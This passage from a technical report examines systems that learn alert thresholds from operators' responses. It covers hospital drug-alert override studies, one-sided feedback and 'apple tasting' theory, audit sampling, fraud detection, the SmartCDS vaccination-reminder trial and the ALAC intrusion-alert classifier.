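| Drug allergies (hospital inpatients) | 18% | 97% | 21% | 86% |

Clinicians accepted kidney and allergy alerts at nearly the same rate, so a system that learned from acceptance would treat them almost alike. If the estimates are roughly right, suppressing 100 kidney alerts would remove 77 true warnings, compared with 21 for 100 allergy alerts.

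The estimates could be off in either direction. Some accepted alerts were surely false, and an override can be appropriate even when the danger is real. For example, a doctor may reasonably override a true alert, knowingly prescribe two interacting drugs, and order extra blood tests. Poly and colleagues found that "will monitor" was one of the most common reasons for overriding. The interaction figures also apply the habits of the heaviest overriders to everyone.

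Five of the 23 studies in the review looked for injuries caused by drugs, and all five found more after inappropriate overrides. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato and Seger, 2017) examined more than 47,000 overridden alerts from intensive care. The vast majority of the overrides were appropriate and harmless, but the researchers identified seven injuries, which were more likely after inappropriate overrides. Masud and colleagues cite a later estimate of a sixfold increase in risk. These findings are observational, and patients whose doctors make poor overrides may differ in other ways. The findings still point to a weakness in any system that counts all rejects equally, because a few harmful ones barely change the average of tens of thousands.

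Most audits check only rejected alerts, but Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) also checked accepted ones in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*. They sampled 382 medication alerts from an emergency department in Seoul, 200 logged as overridden and 182 as accepted. Reviewers found that 7.0% of the overridden alerts were relevant to the patient, compared with 7.7% of the accepted ones. The logged response was therefore almost useless for telling whether an alert was true.

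The main reason was that many doctors removed a prescription when the alert appeared and then entered it again. The researchers counted a repeat within 48 hours as an override, which brought the total to 355. At least 155 of the 182 apparent accepts were therefore overrides. This may be an extreme case, because the sample came from the 20 alerts that doctors overrode most, and the alerts were passive, so doctors could carry on without responding to them.

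### Why people reject alerts about real dangers

The comments clinicians type when they override an alert give some idea of their reasons. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, collected 3,919 such comments on eight alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The table gives a few of the reasons, with a plausible reading of each.

| Alert | Reason for the override | Was there a real need? | What might help |
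|---|---|---|---|
| Offer naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses | Patient already has it | Yes, but someone had met it | Check existing prescriptions |
| Flu vaccine due | Patient declined | Yes | Stop repeating the alert for this patient |
| Flu vaccine due | Defer to the primary team | Yes | Send the alert to that team |
| Child's warning score is high | Medical team already at the bedside | Yes | Pause the alert while the team is there |
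| Flu vaccine due | Out of season | No | Switch the alert off outside the flu season |

A higher threshold would reduce irritating alerts, but it would not solve any of these problems. It would also remove warnings for patients who had no naloxone prescription or whose medical team was elsewhere.

Operators may also reject a suggestion because of its source. Air traffic controllers have rejected their own earlier solutions when these appeared as a computer's advice.

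Operators also reject some alerts out of habit. At the hospital where prescribers overrode 98.9% of drug allergy alerts, Masud and colleagues found that they overrode 98.5% of those about potentially life-threatening reactions. Physicians there told the researchers that they often expected an alert and picked a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default option.

Whether clinicians accept an alert also depends on how many others they receive. Ancker and colleagues tested whether overload or desensitisation better explained low acceptance, and their results supported overload. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 15.8% of them, while those who received fewer accepted 26.7%. A system that learned a threshold for each clinician, with a cutoff of 20% acceptance, would suppress reminders only for the first group. That might relieve the overload,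 but the acceptance rates would not show that these clinicians were short of attention and that their reminders were as useful as anyone else's.

A clinician's overall workload, measured by patients or visits per year, did not predict acceptance. But these yearly totals could easily hide the effect of a busy afternoon.

Acceptance did fall with repetition. In a typical clinician's records, 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts were repeats for the same patient in the same year. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders was associated with a 10% drop in acceptance. Repeats may be less informative, which lowers $v$ in the formula, or clinicians may stop reading alerts they have seen before, which lowers $q$. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right, because they had more than a million alerts and did not review which ones were appropriate.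 A system that learns from the same records could not tell either. The difference matters because the first explanation is a reason to suppress repeats, while the second may only be a reason to display them differently.

Some of the variation in acceptance is associated with the operator's profession. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%. After adjustment for differences in their patients and workload, the ratio was about 4.5, but there were only 19 nurse practitioners and the plausible range is 1.7 to 12. The two professions accepted reminders at similar rates, so a single correction for each profession would not work across alert types.

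### Can operators find the right threshold?

If responses are hard to interpret, a designer could let operators set the threshold directly. Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, argue that users often cannot do this well because they react strongly to false alarms, which makes it hard to judge where the threshold should be, and because they have trouble collecting the information they need to choose it.

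With the example detector, that information arrives slowly. A nurse who handles 100 cases a week would get about five false alarms a week but only one miss every ten weeks, and might never learn about the miss. At the higher threshold in the report's first table, there would be one false alarm a week and a miss about every four weeks. The nurse would notice the drop in false alarms almost at once but would take months to notice the extra misses, even if every miss were discovered.

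Laboratory experiments suggest that good information is not enough for people to set alarm thresholds well. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues had 72 engineering students inspect simulated products with the help of a warning light. The students knew how common faults were and how many points they lost for each mistake, and they could adjust the light's threshold after every ten products. When the penalty for false alarms went from being lower than the penalty for misses to being higher, the best threshold rose by 1.7 units on a logarithmic scale. The students raised theirs by less than 0.5 and did not improve with practice.

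Showing students the precision of each possible setting made them respond almost correctly to changes in how common faults were, but not to changes in how serious each kind of error was. Many said they looked for a setting where one measure of accuracy was about 95% and another about 85%. When dangers are rare and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best precision for the example detector is about 12%, so a person who insisted on 85% would miss most of the dangers.

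Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, tested whether people can recognise a threshold that suits them. Forty-seven participants corrected texts with two simulated spell-checkers, one more sensitive than the other. Thirty-five preferred one of the two, but no clear majority of them chose the one with which they had made fewer mistakes. Better spellers were no more likely to do so.

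A system that learns from responses avoids some of this, because judging the case at hand is easier than choosing a policy for all future cases. Botzer and colleagues provide some support for this. Their students set the threshold badly but responded to the alerts fairly well, following the warning light for 90% to 95% of products when the best strategy was to follow it every time. However, the software told them after each decision whether they had been right, and most operators don't get that feedback.

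Both of Meyer and Sheridan's obstacles also arise here, in a different form. An operator annoyed by false alarms may start to reject true alerts, and when $q$ changes over time in this way, the learned threshold changes too. The missing information is still unavailable, because operators can respond only to alerts that the system issues.

The spell-checker experiment also shows that acceptance and performance can conflict. On the easy texts, the sensitive checker marked all 13 misspellings and 9 correct words, while the less sensitive one marked 7 misspellings and 3 correct words. A perfect speller would therefore accept 59% of the sensitive checker's marks and 70% of the other's. A step rule with a target of 70% would move this person to the less sensitive setting. Yet the more able participants left 30% fewer errors in the easy texts with the sensitive checker, probably because they could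 dismiss its false alarms fairly easily. The evidence for this effect of ability is limited, since it appeared only on easy texts and with only one of the two measures of ability.

### Can better labels fix the problem?

A designer can ask operators why they rejected an alert. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) tested a reason code that should identify false alarms directly. In six intensive-care units, 22 of 493 clinicians used the code, for only 268 of 26,501 overrides. Reviewers checked 93 of these overrides and judged 66% appropriate. For allergy alerts, 40 of 48 overrides were judged appropriate, compared with none of 15 for drug-interaction alerts.

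The interaction result may partly reflect a disagreement about what "inaccurate" means. The reviewers counted an override as inappropriate if the interaction put the patient at any risk, however rare the harm. The doctors may have meant that the risk was too small to matter under close monitoring. The two groups were in effect using different thresholds, so replacing one group's labels with the other's also changes how much weight the system learns to give missed events relative to false alarms.

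Free-text comments can reveal faults that a code would miss. Liu and colleagues describe an alert that recommended insulin for emergency patients. Doctors often overrode it, commenting that the patient was already on insulin. Investigators found that the alert's logic was overlooking some earlier doses. In another project, a simple text classifier picked out important comments and helped researchers find malfunctions in 26% of a hospital's alert rules.

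Reading the comments takes time because Vanderbilt's clinicians wrote 85,886 of them in a year. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, summarise the reasons for overriding each of the eight alerts. Five experts then rated its summaries and those of two physicians. On a five-point scale, the model's summaries scored 3.4 for completeness and 4.0 for usefulness, while the physicians' scored 2.7 and 3.9. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the summaries helped anyone improve an alert.

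What a doctor does after clicking can be a better label than the click. In the Seoul study, Park and colleagues used repeated prescriptions and patients' records to work out which alerts doctors had actually followed. Of the 21 alerts they followed, 13 (62%) were relevant, compared with 15 (4%) of the 355 they overrode. The same responses had seemed uninformative when judged from the log. The numbers are small, and the reviewers often disagreed about whether a response was appropriate. Their agreement was 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.79 to 0.97 in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed.

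A patient's past treatment can also help show whether an alert was false. Masud and colleagues found that 52% of allergy alerts concerned a drug that the patient had received since the allergy was recorded. If the patient tolerated the drug, the alert was probably a false alarm, whether or not the prescriber accepted it. Prescribers accepted nearly the same share of alerts whether the patient had taken the drug before (1.0%) or not (1.2%). The researchers estimate that hospitals could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of allergy alerts, but they did not test this, and a record that a patient received a drug does not prove that the patient tolerated it.

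Second reviewers can estimate $q$ and $r$ from a sample of alerts, and the system can then use the formula at the start of this section to calculate precision from the acceptance rate. On Ward B, where the acceptance rate is 30%, an audit that found $q=0.6$ and $r=0$ would give the true precision of 50%. If the sample contained 50 true alerts, the estimate of $q$ would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Finding those 50 would take about 100 reviews on Ward B, about 330 at a precision of 15%, and about 5,000 at 1%.

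Audits also go out of date. In Poly and colleagues' review, one intensive-care study found that 27% of kidney alert overrides were appropriate in data from 2009 to 2011, and another found that 87.5% were appropriate in data from 2016 and 2017. A correction based on the earlier figure would have treated most of the later false alarms as true.

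## What can the system learn about alerts it no longer shows?

The corrections in the previous section all start from an alert that somebody saw. Once the system suppresses an alert, nobody accepts or rejects it, so the system's training data doesn't show if the danger was real. This is one-sided feedback, in which the system learns whether it was right only when it issues an alert.

### Why wrong suppressions last

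If a system keeps showing a useless alert, operators' rejects eventually push the alert below the cutoff. But if it suppresses a useful alert, it gets no more responses to that alert, so its estimate doesn't change. Suppose the system switches off any alert type after 20 rejects in a row. Even if operators never make a mistake, it will switch off an alert type that is true 10% of the time after about 72 alerts on average, and that type will then stay off for good. It will also eventually switch off an alert type that is true 30% of the time, after about 4,200 alerts on average.

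More data of the same kind can make the error worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example that can easily be adapted to alarms. Suppose every case is dangerous, but the system issues alerts for only one kind, which makes up 10% of cases. All of those alerts prove true, so the rule fits them perfectly, and retraining on them pushes it as far in the same direction as the settings allow. With labels for every case, training would have moved the rule to the opposite end of the range, where every case triggers an alert.

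One remedy is to assume a range for the probability of danger in each unlabelled case and train against the worst value in that range. In a lending simulation, this gave results close to those of training with every label. The guarantee depends on how narrow the ranges are, and for a suppressed alert that nobody has checked, the only safe range is 0 to 100%.

A system that uses one model for all alerts can learn slightly more about the alerts it suppresses than one that keeps separate tallies, because similar alerts that it still shows carry some information about them. If danger rises smoothly with the score, alerts just above the threshold give some indication of the danger just below it. Only labels from below the threshold can show whether the pattern continues there.

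### Apple tasting

Computer scientists call learning from one-sided feedback "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) describes the original setting, a packaging plant where a worker judges apples by their looks. The worker can taste an apple to find out whether it is bad, but a tasted apple can't be sold. If the apple goes to market untasted, the worker doesn't find out whether it was bad.

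In the formal version, $T$ cases arrive one after another. The learner predicts "positive" (an alert) or "negative" (silence) for each, and sees the true label only after predicting "positive". Its regret is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best fixed rule $h$ in some class, chosen with hindsight:

$$R(T) = \mathbb{E}[\text{learner's mistakes}] - \min_h\,(\text{mistakes of } h).$$

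A class of rules is learnable if some learner's regret always grows more slowly than $T$, so its regret per case shrinks towards zero.

Suppose that exactly one type of case, out of an unlimited number, is dangerous. With full feedback, a system that starts out silent makes one mistake, sees it, and never makes another. Under apple tasting it doesn't find out about the mistake, so it must issue some alerts that it expects to be false. An early strategy by Helmbold and colleagues turns a random share $p$ of silences into alerts. This costs at most $pT$ false alarms, and the dangerous type appears $1/p$ times on average before a random alert catches it. The total,

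$$pT + \frac{1}{p},$$

is smallest when $p = 1/\sqrt{T}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{T}$. Over 10,000 cases, the system would issue random alerts for 1% of silent cases, at a cost of up to 100 false alarms and about 100 misses. In the opposite situation, where every type but one is dangerous, a system that always issues alerts makes a single false alarm and learns from it.

Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, prove that no strategy can beat the $\sqrt{T}$ rate in the first situation. More generally, if some rule in the class is always right, the worst-case number of mistakes under the best strategy stays below a constant, grows like $\sqrt{T}$, or grows in proportion to $T$, depending on the class. Alarms rarely have a rule that is always right. Without one, the best achievable regret lies between

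$$\sqrt{\frac{LT}{8}} \quad\text{and}\quad 3\sqrt{LT\ln T},$$

where $L$, the Littlestone dimension, measures how complex the class is. These results allow the cases to arrive in the worst possible order. They also assume that an alert always reveals the truth, which an accept or a reject does not, and they count a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

Partial-monitoring theory, the wider field that covers apple tasting, classes the problem as "easy" because regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best threshold, grows only like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ cases. For an alarm, learning can still be very slow. If a system chooses among 100 candidate thresholds, Raman and colleagues' method has a regret of at most $3\sqrt{T\ln 100}$, or about 6,400 extra mistakes in a million cases. For the example detector from the earlier sections, the best threshold makes about 6,600 mistakes per million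 cases when both kinds of error are equally bad. An alarm that never sounds makes 10,000, only 3,400 more, so the guarantee does not rule out performance this poor until about 3.6 million cases.

Grant and Leslie study Thompson sampling with different penalties for false alarms and misses. This method keeps a range of plausible models, draws one at random for each case, and takes the best action under that model. The draws differ most where labels are scarce, so the system experiments most there. In a simulation with 1,000 cases and 20 features per case, Thompson sampling caught 88% of positive cases with a precision of 89%. A more cautious method caught all of them, but issued so many alerts that its precision was 53%. The simulation penalized false alarms more than misses (1 against 0.7), the reverse of most safety alarms, so the methods may rank differently in a hospital.

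A live alarm takes cases in the order they arrive, but a pharmacist reviewing last week's suppressed alerts can choose the order. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) analyses a learner that can do the same. Choosing the order can help a great deal. If every alert above some unknown score were true and every alert below it false, the pharmacist could start at the highest score, work down, and find the cutoff after checking only one false alert.

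A clever order of review helps much less when any of many unrelated alert types could be the dangerous one. Suppose there are 10,000 suppressed alerts, 100 of each of 100 types. Checking one alert of each type means about 100 needless checks, while skipping a type risks 100 misses, so mistakes of both kinds together still grow roughly as the square root of the number of alerts. They grow at the same rate when no rule is always right, as with real risk scores. A reasonable number of alerts must therefore still be checked, even when the order of review is clever.

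### What fraud investigators never see

Banks have dealt with one-sided feedback for years. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) calls it the alert–feedback interaction. A classifier picks the riskiest card transactions, investigators phone the cardholders, and the bank uses the answers to retrain the classifier before it picks the next day's transactions. Other labels come later, when customers dispute a charge. After a set period, the bank treats every undisputed transaction as genuine, including frauds that nobody noticed.

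The researchers compared classifiers trained on different labels, using about 54 million transactions from 2014 and 2015. They assumed investigators could check 100 cards a day. The table gives the precision of the top alerts and the area under the ROC curve for all transactions.

| Labels used in training | Precision of top alerts | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' answers only | 73% | 0.87 |
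| Delayed labels for all transactions | 57% | 0.94 |
| Both, in separate classifiers with averaged scores | 77% | 0.94 |
| All labels without delay (not possible in practice) | 63% | 0.96 |

The classifier that learned only from investigators' answers had more precise alerts than the one trained on every label, but it was the worst at ranking all transactions. A bank that monitored only alert precision would have missed this weakness.

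Importance weighting, a standard correction, gives more weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones. Here it lowered precision from 73% to 68%, probably because investigators are most likely to check the riskiest transactions, so the correction reduced the influence of probable frauds. A more basic problem is that such corrections usually assume every case has some chance of getting a label, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes. Below a fixed alert threshold that chance is zero, so weighting cannot correct for the missing labels.

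"Selective labels" is the general name for outcomes that become visible only after certain decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to explain the problem. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have failed to appear. In medicine, a doctor's decision to order a test determines which patients get a diagnosis.

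Selective labels can even reverse what a model learns. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The training labels showed which emergency patients needed a stent or bypass after doctors had examined their arteries with a catheter. Among such patients, the models' area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, was 0.740 to 0.770. Among patients without heart tests, it fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, measured against serious heart events within 30 days. Some of the drop could come from the change of outcome, but a poor substitute label would normally pull the figure towards 0.5, not below it.

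The proposed explanation is that doctors send a patient with a normal ECG for the invasive test only if something else worries them, such as the patient's symptoms. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore go with hidden disease, and a model can learn to treat it as a warning sign. In a second dataset, models trained on kinds of heart attack that show clearly on an ECG still had an area of 0.680 to 0.709 among untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which often doesn't show on an ECG, had an area of 0.310. An alarm could learn the same error if its only labels for cases where it stayed silent came from patients whom a doctor had already decided to investigate.

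### How large should an audit sample be?

Reviewing a random sample of suppressed alerts gives each one some chance of being labeled. Suppose a system suppresses 1,000 alerts a week, nearly all of them false, until circumstances change and 1%, or 10 a week, are true. Reviewers who check a random 2% look at 20 alerts a week and find a true one every five weeks on average, and in five weeks the system suppresses about 50 true alerts.

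| Share checked | Checks per week | Average wait for first find | True alerts by then | Wait for a 95% chance of a find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10 weeks | 100 | 30 weeks |
| 2% | 20 | 5 weeks | 50 | 15 weeks |
| 5% | 50 | 2 weeks | 20 | 6 weeks |
| 10% | 100 | 1 week | 10 | 3 weeks |
| 20% | 200 | half a week | 5 | 9 days |

A higher audit rate finds true alerts sooner, but each one still takes about 100 checks to find. The number of true alerts that occur before the audit finds one is, on average, one divided by the audit rate, however common true alerts are. A 2% audit misses about 50 before it finds one, whether that takes five weeks or five years.

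Finding one true alert is also weak evidence that the threshold is wrong. If only 0.1% of suppressed alerts were true, which might be acceptable, 100 checks would have a 10% chance of finding one. A hospital could instead wait until it finds at least two in 300 checks. That happens about 4% of the time when 0.1% of suppressed alerts are true and 80% of the time when 1% are. Collecting 300 checks takes 15 weeks at a 2% audit rate and three weeks at 10%. If 1% of suppressed alerts are true, the system would suppress about 150 true alerts in 15 weeks and 30 in three weeks.

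Reviewers can find true alerts faster by checking more of the suppressed alerts just below the threshold. Suppose the 200 highest-scoring suppressed alerts contain eight of the ten true ones. If reviewers spend 15 of their 20 weekly checks on those and five on the other 800, they find a true alert about every 12 days instead of every five weeks. To estimate the total, they must weight each find by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a find in the low-scoring group counts as 160 true alerts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) uses similar weighting when a system sees only the result of the option it picked, and its method requires the chance of trying each option to stay above zero. In the hospital example, reviewers would find a true alert in the low-scoring group only once every 80 weeks, which is a serious gap if a new danger gets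 low scores.

*Hidden Tails* (2026) gives a more formal way to choose which cases to check. It ranks them by how much learning each outcome would reduce uncertainty about the worst losses, per unit of cost.

### Comparing the ways to get missing labels

Audits are one option. The system can also explore, which means showing operators some alerts it would normally suppress. The hospital can switch suppression off from time to time, as the SmartCDS team did in alternating weeks, or wait to see what happens to the patients. The table compares these options using the same 1,000 suppressed alerts a week, 10 of them true, and assumes that reviewers and operators always recognise a true alert.

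| Method | Extra alerts for operators | True alerts before the first find |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reviewers audit 10% | None | 10 |
| System shows operators a random 10% | 100 a week | 10 |
| Suppression off one week in ten | 1,000 in that week | About 40 |
| Outcomes recorded after 30 days | None | About 43, or more if some harms go unrecorded |

Unlike a late audit, exploration shows the operator the alert in time to act. Its labels are worse than an audit's because they are ordinary accepts and rejects. If operators accept only half of the true alerts, about 20 true alerts will occur before the first accept, instead of 10.

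Exploration also uses up investigators' attention. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) tested it on 12 million card transactions in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*. Investigators could check 100 transactions a day, and spending five of those checks on random transactions gave significantly worse detection than checking only the riskiest. This is unsurprising, because about 0.2% of transactions were fraudulent, so 300 random checks over the 60 days would be expected to find less than one fraud. A test of this length can also show little of the benefit exploration is meant to bring, which is revealing new kinds of fraud that the classifier scores as safe.

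A method that needed no extra checks worked better. Each day, the researchers labelled 1,000 random unchecked transactions as genuine, and the precision of the top 100 alerts rose by 5.84%. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, only about two of those labels would be wrong. Labelling suppressed alerts as false alarms in the same way would be riskier. In the audit example, 10 of every 1,000 such labels would be wrong, and each would reinforce the system's suppression of a real danger.

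FINRA's thresholding software explores by labelling every incoming case. It starts a new round of exploration when the estimated benefit from the last one, added up over the rounds since, outweighs the work of another. This reduces needless checks once the threshold settles, but also leaves fewer checks to catch a later change.

Switching suppression off produces a full set of labels, which lets a hospital re-estimate every threshold at once. But the labels may be unrepresentative. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who receive more reminders accept a smaller share of them, so in a week with 1,000 extra alerts, clinicians could reject useful ones and make them look worthless in the data.

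Later outcomes require no work from operators and cover every case, but they are hard to interpret. Schubert and colleagues point out that not every missed heart problem leads to a serious event within 30 days, and that some events have other causes. Outcomes can also mislead about alerts that operators did see. If a doctor heeds a true warning and prevents the injury, the record contains an alert followed by no harm, just as it would after a false alarm.

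### When is it acceptable to randomise alerts?

The system gets a label only when it shows an alert, so withholding one at random teaches it nothing about whether the alert was true and may leave someone unwarned. Raman and colleagues' method never randomly withholds an alert that all its candidate rules support. It only adds a small chance of an alert when the rules favour silence. Thompson sampling and Dang and colleagues' method can both choose silence by chance, so a hospital using either would need to prevent this for any alert it currently considers worth issuing.

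Extra alerts may also lead staff to overlook warnings that matter more. If a ward sees 100 alerts a week and the system suppresses 1,000, showing a random 10% of the suppressed ones doubles the number staff see. This is a good reason to give most audits to separate reviewers. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that investigators would ignore requests to check transactions that are probably genuine, and busy nurses might well do the same.

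Randomly showing alerts does the least harm just below the threshold, where the expected harm from an alert and from silence is nearly equal. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, showing an alert with a 0.8% chance of being true adds a net expected harm of about a fifth of a false alarm. At a 0.1% chance, the net harm is about nine-tenths of a false alarm. A hospital can set a weekly limit on these extra alerts and use most of them near the threshold.

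Withholding alerts at random can show whether an alert changes what happens to patients, by comparing similar patients with and without it. Labels cannot show this. Doctors may override a true warning because they have already dealt with the danger, in which case removing it would do no harm. Withholding alerts is an experiment on patients, so it needs the usual protections: real uncertainty about whether the alert helps, approval from an ethics committee, and independent monitors who can stop the experiment. It is much easier to defend for a vaccination reminder, which can appear again at the next visit, than for a warning about a life-threatening allergy.

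If an audit of suppressed alerts turns up a true one, the patient may still be in danger. The audit therefore has to happen while there is still time to change treatment, and the reviewer needs a quick way to reach the patient's doctor. A monthly audit may be enough to correct a threshold, but it will usually come too late to help the patients in the sample.

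## What happened when such systems were built and tried?

### A hospital reminder, on one week and off the next

In early 2019, NYU Langone Health tried SmartCDS, its system for suppressing shingles vaccination reminders, on real appointments for six weeks. The number of alerts that interrupt clinicians there had grown from 13 in 2012 to 107 in 2018, and in December 2018 only 6.4% of shingles reminders led to a vaccine order. Chen and colleagues describe SmartCDS as the first machine-learning system to suppress alerts in practice.

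The classifier relied most on the clinician's own response history, over the past month and over a longer period, and also used the clinician's role and number of recent visits. It made its predictions a day ahead, from the list of upcoming appointments, so nothing that came up during the visit could bring back a suppressed reminder.

The reminder appeared in a side tab, where a clinician could order the vaccine, postpone the reminder, override it or ignore it. The team counted everything except ignoring it as a response, so a clinician would have lost most of the reminders by ignoring them, but not by overriding every one. The reminder appeared only for patients who met its eligibility rules, so many of the suppressed reminders were probably correct.

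In past records, clinicians had ignored all but 15 of the 6,490 reminders that the classifier ranked lowest, which made up half of the test set. The team estimated that suppressing the lower-ranked half would reduce vaccine orders by about 1%, and chose that cutoff with clinical staff. They then alternated weeks with and without suppression, for three weeks of each.

| Weekly average | Suppression off | Suppression on | Change |
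|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders shown | 6,123.7 | 3,541.0 | −42.2% |
| Reminders with a response | 1,162.3 | 1,118.3 | −3.8% |
| Vaccine orders | 331.3 | 326.3 | −1.5% |
| Reminders per order | 18.5 | 10.9 | −41% |

Reminders fell by less than half, partly because the system could not yet handle walk-in visits.

The drop in vaccine orders has a P value of .38, meaning that if suppression had no effect on orders, chance would produce a drop at least this large 38% of the time. Three weeks of each kind can reveal only large effects, so this result is not evidence that suppression was harmless. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval from about 60 fewer orders a week to about 50 more, so the trial could have missed a loss of up to 18%. With weekly counts this variable, a trial would need about half a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% drop, and more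 than 12 years for the 1% drop that the team expected.

Chen and colleagues compared weekly totals because they could not record responses to reminders that never appeared. In the test on past records, clinicians had responded to 0.23% of the lowest-ranked reminders. At that rate, removing about 2,580 reminders a week should have reduced weekly responses by about six, but they fell by 44. The gap could be due to chance (P=.20) or to the classifier working less well on new appointments than on old records.

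The share of reminders that got a response rose from 19% to 32%. Removing reminders that clinicians would have ignored raises this share even if nobody behaves differently, so the rise doesn't show that they paid more attention. The response rate fell gradually over the six weeks, and the trial was too short to show whether it would have kept falling. The same clinicians worked in both kinds of week, so habits formed in one could carry over into the next. Chen and colleagues also mention seasonal effects as a possible bias, and planned randomised trials with other alerts.

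Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed reminder does. If the measured averages are right, the hospital avoided about 517 reminders for each vaccine order it lost. At the unfavorable end of the confidence interval, it avoided only 43. Even 43 might be acceptable for a vaccination reminder, since the patient can get the vaccine at a later visit. The same result would be worrying for an alarm that signals when a patient has stopped breathing, because a missed alarm can't be made up for later.

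SmartCDS also took a lot of work for one type of alert. The tasks that Chen and colleagues list add up to about six months, half of it spent building the classifier. The rest went into connecting it to the hospital's records, setting up error logs and making a dashboard to show sudden changes in the number of reminders or orders.

### An early system that learned from a security analyst

Computer security researchers had tried the idea much earlier. *Alert Classification to Reduce False Positives in Intrusion Detection* (Pietraszek, 2006) presents ALAC (Adaptive Learner for Alert Classification), which learns from an analyst's verdicts to separate alerts about real attacks from false alarms. ALAC came from work at IBM's Zurich laboratory that was first published in 2004.

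ALAC learns if–then rules that the analyst can read. One rule classifies an alert as false if the same kind of alert has recently appeared, the same machine has recently been a target, and ALAC has classified no alert as an attack in the last minute. ALAC needs more than the alert itself to learn such rules, so Pietraszek added each machine's location in the network, its operating system, and the number of related alerts in the previous 1, 5 and 30 minutes.

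Some of these facts depend on ALAC's own earlier classifications. If ALAC wrongly labels the first alert in an attack as false, its rules may treat the following alerts as false too, because there seems to have been no attack so far.

In recommender mode, ALAC labels every alert. The analyst still checks every label but can start with the likely attacks. In agent mode, ALAC discards alerts that it classifies as false with at least 90% confidence and sends the rest to the analyst. It also sends the analyst a random sample of the alerts it would otherwise discard, so that it keeps getting verdicts on such alerts.

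Pietraszek gave real attacks 50 times as much weight as false alarms in training, which corresponds to a threshold of about 2% under the cost rule. Pietraszek chose the weighting because it gave a reasonable balance of errors on the first dataset, and did not derive it from the cost of an attack.

ALAC rebuilds its rules from all labelled alerts whenever its accuracy, weighted towards attacks, falls below a set level. If it starts discarding a new kind of attack in agent mode, only the random sample can trigger a rebuild.

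Pietraszek tested ALAC without an analyst, by replaying labelled alerts in their original order and using the labels as the analyst's verdicts. One dataset came from a simulated military network with scripted attacks. The other came from a month of traffic on a real corporate network, and Pietraszek labelled its alerts himself. The table gives the error rates. Agent mode used a 25% random sample.

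| Data | Mode | Attack alerts labelled false | False alarms labelled as attacks | False alarms discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network | Recommender | 2.4% | 2.5% | None |
| Simulated network | Agent | 2.6% | 2.5% | Over 60% |
| Corporate network | Recommender | 0.45% | 10% | None |
| Corporate network | Agent | 0.65% | 13% | Over 38% |

Many of the alerts the agent misclassified still reached the analyst, either in the random sample or because ALAC's confidence was too low for it to discard them. The agent discarded about 1.2% of attack alerts unseen on the simulated network and about 0.3% on the corporate network.

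Pietraszek was surprised that the agent did almost as well as the recommender despite getting fewer verdicts. This was probably because discarding false alarms left a larger share of attacks in the training data, which had much the same effect as giving attacks more weight. The agent misclassified too many alerts when the sampling rate was below 10%, and it saved the analyst little work when the rate was much above 50%.

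In the corporate network dataset, ALAC stopped rebuilding its rules after about the first 30% of the alerts. It was still rebuilding them often near the end of the simulated network dataset, where most attacks came in the last two weeks.

Attacks were far more common in these datasets than they usually are. About 24% of the alerts were true, compared with 0.31% of the alerts Pietraszek collected from 20 customers of a commercial security service. Those customers averaged 3,896 alerts a day each, 12 of them true. If ALAC made errors on those alerts at the same rate as on the simulated network, it would label about 97 false alarms a day as attacks for each customer, along with nearly all of the 12 true alerts. Its precision would be about 11%, or about 2% with the 13% error rate from the corporate network.

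Being able to read the rules helped to expose bad ones. When Pietraszek had ALAC learn rules that describe false alarms, some were much too general. One dismissed every alert from any machine inside the network whose operating system was classed as "other", so an attacker who took over such a machine could have worked from it without anyone seeing an alert. A person can spot this flaw by reading the rule, but would have trouble finding it in a model that gives only a score.

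### Asking a person about the doubtful cases

Pietraszek extended ALAC with classifiers that leave uncertain alerts to a person. These classifiers apply two thresholds to the same score. The system discards alerts below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper one as attacks, and leaves those in between undecided. In one experiment, leaving 10% of the alerts undecided cut the misclassification cost by up to 87%.

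Pietraszek also worked out when a middle band is worthwhile. If a person's check costs $c$ and always gives the right answer, asking can reduce the total cost only if

$$c < \frac{C_{\text{false}}\,C_{\text{miss}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

Suppose the loss is 1 for asking a person to check an alert, 10 for wrongly blocking a customer's connection and 50 for missing an attack. Asking is worthwhile because its loss is below the limit of 500/60, or about 8.3. The system should discard alerts with less than a 2% chance of being true, block the connection automatically when the chance is above 90%, and ask a person about everything in between.

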